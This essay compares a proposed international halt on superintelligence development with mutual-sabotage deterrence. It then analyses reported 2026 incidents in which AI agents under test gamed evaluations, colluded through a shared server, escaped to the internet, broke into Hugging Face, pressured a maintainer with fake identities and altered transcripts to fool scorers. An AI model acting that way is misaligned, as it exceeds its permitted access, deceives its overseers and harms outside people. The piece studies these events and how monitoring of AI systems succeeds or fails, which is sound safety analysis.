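The promise not to retaliate seems credible when the target is a small country that has defied both great powers, but much less so when the target is one of the two. If an American missile hit a Chinese data center, Article XII would be unlikely to stop the Chinese government from retaliating. The draft therefore has the same weakness as every other proposal for stopping a hostile great power, and it depends on both governments wanting the halt to last.

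### Does a halt contradict the claim of 2022?

Yudkowsky claimed in 2022 that no AI weak enough to be safe could stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. The draft relies on inspectors, cameras, power measurements, informants and spies to do this, with armies in reserve, rather than on an AI. It therefore resembles a treaty that human inspectors can enforce without AI, which his claim doesn't rule out.

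He also said that restraint only delays disaster unless progress in hardware and software stops completely. The draft treaty is meant to meet that condition, with some articles that restrict chips and others that restrict research, but it doesn't fully do so. Factories may keep making chips under supervision, though the Council can cap the number. Medium-sized training runs may also continue, and inspectors would test the resulting models because the team expects that some progress may be impossible to stop. By that 2022 standard, the treaty would probably also delay superintelligence without preventing it forever.

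The view of politics has changed since 2022, when Yudkowsky dismissed Critch's emergency powers as impossible in real life. He and the institute now ask governments for much more than Critch did. The team wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt, and it sketched a slower route that starts with joint declarations and builds up to the full treaty. It expects leaders to act once they understand the danger.

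One can consistently believe that a treaty is unlikely and that every other way out is even less likely. But the change brings MIRI closer to Christiano, who argued in 2022 that ordinary politics was a better bet than a company with overwhelming force. They now disagree mostly about how much alignment research can achieve before the politics succeeds.

### What the delay is for

Even if a halt only delays the danger and eventually fails, it could still be worth having if something useful can happen in the meantime. The 2022 argument doesn't rule that out.

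Suppose that solving alignment could take any length of time up to 50 years, with each equally likely. If superintelligence is five years away, researchers have a 10 percent chance of solving alignment first. If a halt postpones superintelligence by 20 years and then collapses, they have 25 years and a 50 percent chance. Even a temporary halt would therefore make them five times as likely to succeed in time. If alignment takes at least a century, the same halt doesn't improve the odds, but it still gives everyone alive another 20 years, which most people would value.

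MIRI's draft treaty has no expiry date. The team suggests lifting the restrictions when alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving the problems they set themselves, and when experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious project, supervised worldwide, to build the superintelligence. The team also wants time to address other problems, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power. It thinks a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. It designed a treaty that can last for decades because leaders can always end a long halt early.

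Researchers may not be able to use all that time well, because it is hard to study how a more capable AI misbehaves if nobody may build one. Christiano and others hope to have AI do the alignment research, and a halt would deny them the most capable systems. The team replies that an early AGI may be too weak to solve alignment, while one strong enough may already be misaligned, and it calls relying on this plan an irresponsible gamble. That fear is reasonable, but if an early AGI may be too weak, there is also reason to doubt that human researchers with weaker tools will solve alignment in 20 years.

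How a halt ends matters as much as its length. The draft treaty lets existing chips keep running because people benefit from current AI. A government that broke the treaty would already have data centers full of chips and could start at once. If governments instead destroyed the chips and chip factories, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild them, giving the others far longer to react. The team also foresees that leaders who suspect a secret project may have to decide whether to abandon the treaty and build a superintelligence themselves.

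Monitoring a halt is harder and more intrusive if it starts after someone has trained a dangerous model, because inspectors then have to watch what people do with finished models as well as what they train. The team judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously require this extra monitoring, but inspectors would have to repeat that judgment for each new generation. The team also estimates that a unilateral American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the two countries would gain perhaps a couple of years if nobody enforced it on other countries.

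### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A treaty may be unnecessary at first if powerful states will stop each other anyway. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return.

1. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could dominate every rival, and might find a way to cancel their nuclear deterrents.
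2. A state that built one and lost control of it would endanger its rivals too.
3. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds, whichever of these they expect.
4. They are able to, because the largest data centers are easy to find and hard to protect.
5. A government that knows all this will not try for dominance in the first place.

The attacks would escalate in steps. Spies would first read the developers' messages. If that wasn't enough, hackers might secretly spoil a training run or make its chips fail more often. Training runs often go wrong on their own, so the victim might never be sure it had been sabotaged. Next would come open cyberattacks on the data center or its power plant, then missiles, and finally threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. A state could bury its data center, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction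 would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total.

Here, saboteurs use monitoring to decide which projects to attack and which to leave alone, such as a data center that only runs a public chatbot. The threat of attack also gives each government a reason to let inspectors in and show that its projects are harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI inspectors for this, much like the joint inspector described earlier. They call the idea "speculative but increasingly plausible".

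*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want exactly the capabilities that would trigger one, and because without verification or the threat of force each side would suspect the other of cheating and carry on. MIRI's draft provides for both verification and force, so the objection about cheating doesn't apply to it. The objection about armed forces still does, and the draft's only answer is that leaders will change their minds when they understand the danger.

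### Where is the line?

Nobody can overlook a nuclear attack, and Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that this clear red line is part of why nuclear deterrence works. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* compares the MAIM proposal with established conditions for deterrence, such as a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat, and concludes that its current form does not meet the conditions for stability.

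Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that their line is AI research carried out entirely by AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* illustrates why this would be dangerous. If one AI could do first-rate research at 100 times human speed, its owner could make 10,000 copies of it. Even if together they sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year.

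Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that a line has to be exact. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has yet taken down the power grid. But a blackout is easy to notice, whereas a company can move toward automated research gradually, for instance by letting AI run nine experiments in ten while people approve the results. A foreign government may not be able to tell when those approvals become a formality.

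The line may also come too late. David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, argues that automated research could produce a superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put this at months to years, and that better inspection would let states agree on an earlier line.

The draft treaty sets a much clearer trigger, because it presumes that any unauthorized development above its limits is an attempt to build a superintelligence. That makes a violation easier to prove, but the threat is less credible, since few governments would risk a war over a training run 10 percent above the limit.

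### Striking on a suspicion

A clear line is of little use if a government cannot see whether its rival has crossed it. The government could misread the rival's stock of chips, and it may have many places to monitor. AI Frontiers points out that the United States alone has at least a dozen companies building advanced models, many with several sites. The rival might also spread false reports to make its program look less advanced. Spying creates another problem, because an agent who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence has probably also learned something about how to build it.

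These uncertainties would matter less if waiting were safe. Let p be the probability that a rival is about to achieve dominance, L the loss if it does, and A the expected cost of attacking now, including any retaliation. A government that thinks only about these quantities attacks when

p × L > A

If a government considers the loss a thousand times as bad as the consequences of an attack, a 0.1 percent suspicion is enough to justify attacking. So the more seriously governments take the first step of the argument for MAIM, the less evidence they need before they strike. Each government can also infer that its rival reasons the same way, which gives it another reason to attack first.

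Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they attribute this to the race for superintelligence, not to MAIM. They argue that governments would fear each other's projects under any policy, and that agreed escalation steps, regular talks and inspections should make a panicked attack less likely. This defends MAIM well against the charge that it makes an ordinary race worse, but less well against people who would prefer an agreed halt, because a halt is meant to end the race.

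Barnett and Scher add that AI companies would need security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing their work, but weak enough that a rival state could still watch and sabotage it. No government is likely to ask its companies to keep their security that weak.

### Would the threat deter anyone?

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, argue that even a believable threat might fail, because a state loses about as much by giving up its AI program as it would if a rival destroyed it. It may as well try. Suppose that winning is worth V, the program costs C, rivals wreck it with probability s, and they also impose a penalty P if they do. The state will race if

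(1 − s)V > C + sP

With V = 100, C = 1 and no extra penalty, racing is worthwhile unless sabotage is at least 99 percent likely to work. With a penalty of 50, that threshold falls to 66 percent. Deterrence therefore needs either nearly perfect sabotage or threats that go beyond the data center, which are the most likely to start a war. A government that fears losing control of its own AI will set V lower and be easier to deter. But Hendrycks and colleagues worry that leaders will accept a more than 10 percent chance of losing control because they consider falling behind worse.

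Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a government that insists on racing. That government has to spend money protecting its project, which slows it down, and it reveals its intentions by refusing inspection. They answer RAND's complaint that sabotage is "unilateral and coercive" by arguing that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression.

The historical cases that Hendrycks and colleagues cite support their argument less than they suggest. Bertrand Russell, they recall, proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and the Soviet Union and China both built large nuclear arsenals. States do consider preventive attacks on great powers, but in these cases they decided to accept the rival's nuclear weapons.

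### The two proposals compared

| | MIRI's halt | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action? | Training above the limit, undeclared clusters or forbidden research | A rival's bid for dominance, above all fully automated AI research |
| Who acts? | Inspectors and the Council, then any member state | Rival powers, each for itself |
| How long should it last? | Decades if necessary, until people can build superintelligence safely | Some years, until states agree on something more stable |
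| What does AI add? | Little that the treaty depends on | Inspectors that can keep secrets |

Monitored halts and mutual deterrence have more in common than their supporters' disagreements suggest. The draft's Protective Actions are a form of MAIM with published triggers and a duty to try milder measures first. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and Hendrycks and Khoja think the fear of sabotage will push governments toward inspections and enforceable agreements. Barnett and Scher likewise want research on how to get from the threat of sabotage to an off switch. Governments that don't trust each other enough for a treaty might start with MAIM and negotiate a treaty under the threat of sabotage.

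They would have to negotiate fairly quickly, because MAIM lets every government keep researching better methods as long as it doesn't openly bid for dominance. In time, a dangerous project may no longer need the huge data centers that spies can find and missiles can hit. The halt has this problem only to the extent that its research ban fails.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI inspectors will help when projects become smaller and more scattered. If so, MAIM needs better AI the longer it lasts, whereas the halt is meant to keep the inspectors' task from getting harder. Neither proposal calls for an AI strong enough to stop a project by itself, since governments would stop projects with hackers, sanctions and weapons they already have.

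## What the conduct of AI systems, companies and governments shows

A treaty and a standoff both depend on someone noticing a dangerous project in time and acting on it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and a British government institute each lost control of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Both later published when the trouble began and when they found out. These accounts are useful evidence about how quickly people notice AI doing harm and what they do next. But both organizations could read their own logs and wanted to know what had happened, whereas a defector training a model in secret would try to keep inspectors from finding out.

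### Two tests that got out of hand

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and didn't intend to release. OpenAI ran them in closed environments without direct internet access, and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to see the full extent of what they could do.

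Some of the tasks seem to have been impossible by accident. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other came from those 198. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead of solving the tasks. They found that a shared server OpenAI had set up to supply them with software also let them leave each other messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In less than 13 hours they went from running code on one of its machines to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

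METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They were mainly looking for clues about how OpenAI scored the test. Their written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as outside their task.

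Yudkowsky thought that only superintelligent AIs could bargain with each other against their makers. The agents at OpenAI cooperated without any such bargain, and some ruined their own chance of passing the test so that others could learn how the scoring worked. Most of them were copies of one model with the same problem to solve, so their behavior is poor evidence about how rival governments' AI systems would treat each other. But an agency that uses a model to check copies of the same model shouldn't assume that it is too weak to collude.

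The other accident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, with seven models, open internet access and the developers' filters switched off. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used several fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

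Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI warns against reading much into such figures, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. Out-Law, a legal news service, notes that AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to complete within its limits, but agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too.

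The Hugging Face attack is unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, because the victim reported it to law enforcement before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. Some commentators had wondered whether the year's incidents were stunts to advertise powerful products, according to Out-Law.

### How long it took anyone to notice

| What happened | Began | Who noticed, and when | Delay | Made public |
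|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet during training | 26 May | An OpenAI team, at about the same time | Little or none | By 26 August |
| Agents take administrator control of the shared server | 26 June | A security tool on 27 June; staff saw the full extent on 5 July | 1 to 9 days | By 26 August |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | About 2 days | 16 July |
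| The same attack, as seen from OpenAI | 11 July | OpenAI, on 20 July | 9 days | 21 July |
| Agents at AISI act against people online | 25 July | AISI, on 28 July | 3 days | 4 August |

The last publication date comes from Cyber Daily, and the others from the organizations and investigators involved.

OpenAI connected its agents with the attack a week after Hugging Face had cut them off, though it had received earlier warnings. After the alarm on 27 June, staff correctly traced the activity to the cyber evaluation and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages, but the responders on duty advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had brought the server down, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They rebuilt the server, fixed the security holes they knew about and let cyber evaluations resume on 7 July. Agents regained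 internet access less than two days after the rebuilt server came online.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a company that missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The monitoring had partly worked, and the failure was largely in enforcement, even though the company only had to stop its own test. Nobody had to send inspectors abroad or persuade a hostile government.

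Finding out who was responsible took longer than detecting the attack. Hugging Face could tell that an AI system had broken in, but not whose it was. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files its agents had stored online, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Neither company would have made the connection so easily alone. A government investigating a rival can't expect such cooperation, but it would need to know which project to act against under both the draft halt treaty and mutual deterrence.

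Even Hugging Face's two days were longer than the 13 hours the agents took to take over its systems. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' chain of thought (the reasoning they write out as they work) to training and evaluations. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. If OpenAI meets those targets, agents would have about an hour after detection, rather than the days they had in July.

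OpenAI claims its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI was testing the system against an attack it already understood, and METR's agreement with the company didn't cover checking the claim. The next group of agents may use a method the monitors don't recognize, or reason less openly.

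There are probably also more cases than the known ones. After July, OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity, and by late October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Presumably neither OpenAI nor most of those organizations had noticed the activity when it happened.

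### AI as the analyst

Hugging Face used AI to help detect and investigate an attack, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A language model sorted the alerts from the company's security systems, and the combination of several signals revealed the intrusion. AI agents then went through more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the attackers had done. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

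METR's task was larger. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, with about 1,300 transcripts that were often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for one and about 65 working years for all of them. So the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI.

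This kind of job requires attention more than invention, and METR says it couldn't have done the investigation in that time without AI. But the AI readers were unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. They also tended to describe events from the point of view of the agents they were reading about. When one agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, the AI reader's summary didn't make the deception clear. A second AI reader, brought in to check, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem.

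METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes. It also couldn't rule out that the models reading the logs had deliberately misreported them. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were relying on a model involved in the attack to read the evidence. They found no deliberate misreporting but weren't confident that they would have noticed it. As with dummy projects, a monitoring agency could plant known violations in the logs to measure how often the models fail to report them accurately.

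The logs weren't entirely reliable either. Agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. METR found altered results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, and all the cases it saw were small experiments. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not human readers. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the monitors read a different record from the one METR received. The worry about chip readings was that the owner would falsify them, but at OpenAI the AI altered the record without the owner's knowledge.

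### Does useful AI have to be dangerous?

Yudkowsky's premise is that an AI powerful enough to stop every other AI project could also kill everyone. Nothing that happened in 2026 tested this directly. The agents broke into companies, which is far short of killing everyone, and no AI stopped anyone's project. The events do test a weaker claim, that AI useful for security work can also do serious harm.

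The claim is clearly true for finding software flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announces that a newer model, Astra, is the first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under the company's own rules. Given the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test it found two such flaws along the way. OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers, but an attacker with the same model could have kept them secret and exploited them.

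OpenAI's defensive work in the autumn followed the same pattern. It had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems so that it could fix the weaknesses they found. The agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Brotli's programmers had corrected the mistake in February without knowing it was a security problem, but they hadn't yet released a new version, so the public version was still vulnerable. Defenders needed an AI that could find the flaw before an attacker did, which is also what Christiano's idea of using up free energy requires.

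Reading evidence seems to require a less capable AI. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on its own computers, to investigate an attack by agents built mostly on a leading company's unreleased model. GLM-5.2 isn't necessarily passively safe, since a model that understands an attack may be able to help with one. But its operators needed only a written analysis and didn't have to let it take any action. At AISI, ordinary monitoring of network traffic raised the first alarm, and a human volunteer stopped the malicious code.

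Safeguards on AI models can hinder investigators. Hugging Face first tried to analyze its logs with commercial models, but their filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. OpenAI's cyber filters also blocked METR, which could continue only after OpenAI switched them off. A filter that looks only at the text can't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. So monitoring agencies will probably need AI with fewer restrictions than the public versions have, and they will have to guard it well.

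How dangerous a model is also depends on its training and on the instructions and software it runs with. OpenAI found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to attack other systems during the July evaluation when they had the instructions and software that customers' versions use. It also built a simulated version of that evaluation with tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. If OpenAI is right about Astra, a more capable model can behave better, which would help anyone who hopes to use aligned AI for defense.

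OpenAI designed these tests itself, after it knew what had gone wrong. A model can also pass them and still misbehave in other situations, or misbehave too rarely to show up in the tests. An agent that attacks outside systems in 3 percent of runs has about a 5 percent chance of making no attacks in 100 tests (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Among 20,000 agents, roughly the scale at which OpenAI was working in July, 3 percent would be 600. The tests are encouraging, but they don't show that Astra would be safe if it had permission to break into hidden data centers.

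### Who decides when to stop

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI shut down the research model, paused some of the training for its most advanced models for two weeks, and held back a larger training run until 28 August, when its new security requirements were in place. In September, another research model reached the internet through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, resuming on 1 October. So a leading company will sometimes slow down without an inspector forcing it to, which is some evidence against the view that competition rules out any restraint.

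But the two general pauses lasted 25 days altogether. That is much shorter than the open-weight models' lag, so it wouldn't let them catch up. Another leading company a few weeks behind could gain more from such a pause, and OpenAI accepted that risk. Still, the pauses are weak evidence of whether a company would stop for five years, or for as long as it takes to solve alignment.

OpenAI was also willing to release Astra, a model that it considered critically dangerous in the wrong hands. In August, it said that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level, and on 1 September it confirmed that Astra had. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards first, and it limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Its rules allow such a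 release if the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. But OpenAI wrote those rules, ran many of the tests and judged the result, and it also sells the model.

METR's investigators came from outside OpenAI, but OpenAI set the terms. It chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They couldn't assess its safeguards or its response to the attack. They took no payment and say they noted anything important that OpenAI removed. They also admit that some of their decisions about the text were influenced by knowing that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators, though they stand by their conclusions. The Decoder reports that METR wants broader investigations, which would trace misbehavior to its causes in training and check whether the planned remedies would work. These could take weeks or months.

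Unlike inspectors under the draft halt treaty, METR entered by invitation. It could publish its findings, but it couldn't order a repair or prolong a pause. The difference mattered again in October, when METR and Redwood described a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired everything that affected its production safeguards. The reviewers hadn't verified the repairs, so the public has only the company's word for this.

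AISI is part of a government, but its access depends on similar trust. It can test models without their usual filters because the developers accept it as a partner. Its own accident also points to a problem for any future inspectorate. To judge whether a model is dangerous, inspectors may have to let it try dangerous things and contain it in their own laboratory. AISI found that it had relied too long on an earlier judgment that open internet access was an acceptable risk. It stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alarm, much faster than OpenAI had reacted in June. It plans monitoring that can block an agent during a test.

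### Better habits or late alarms

People who expect safety to come from many small steps can find support in the events after July. In June, OpenAI's staff saw agents misusing the server and let the test continue. In September, the company responded to a more limited escape by stopping training of its best models. In between, it published a detailed account of its mistakes, let outsiders read more than a thousand transcripts and extended its monitoring to work it had barely watched before. AISI also published its mistakes and said it would ask METR to review them. Nobody carried out a pivotal act, and no law appears to have forced most of these changes. This is roughly the gradual process that Critch and Christiano hoped for.

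A more pessimistic reader can point out that these were nearly ideal conditions for monitoring. OpenAI had the logs, the staff, some of the world's best AI and a strong commercial reason to avoid embarrassment, yet the victim noticed first. The September escape came after two months of security improvements. When OpenAI then had agents attack its defenses, they again found ways out of closed environments and onto the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity", which doesn't rule out routes that take more effort.

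Both readings fit the record, but they concern different problems. The improvements so far are in how organizations monitor their own agents. These improvements make it more likely that a careful developer, such as Karnofsky's Magma, could use powerful AI without losing control of it, and are evidence that such a developer can learn within months. But they don't help anyone find a secret project, because a defector won't send its models' reasoning to a foreign inspector or pause when its own monitors raise an alarm.

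Accidents might also expose a defector. The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to reveal a research model that few people outside the company had known about. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes the company describing the model as "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol. Inspectors might likewise discover a secret project with poor security if its agents broke into someone else's computers. But they would learn of the project only after its owners had built a system capable of such an attack, and perhaps of something worse.
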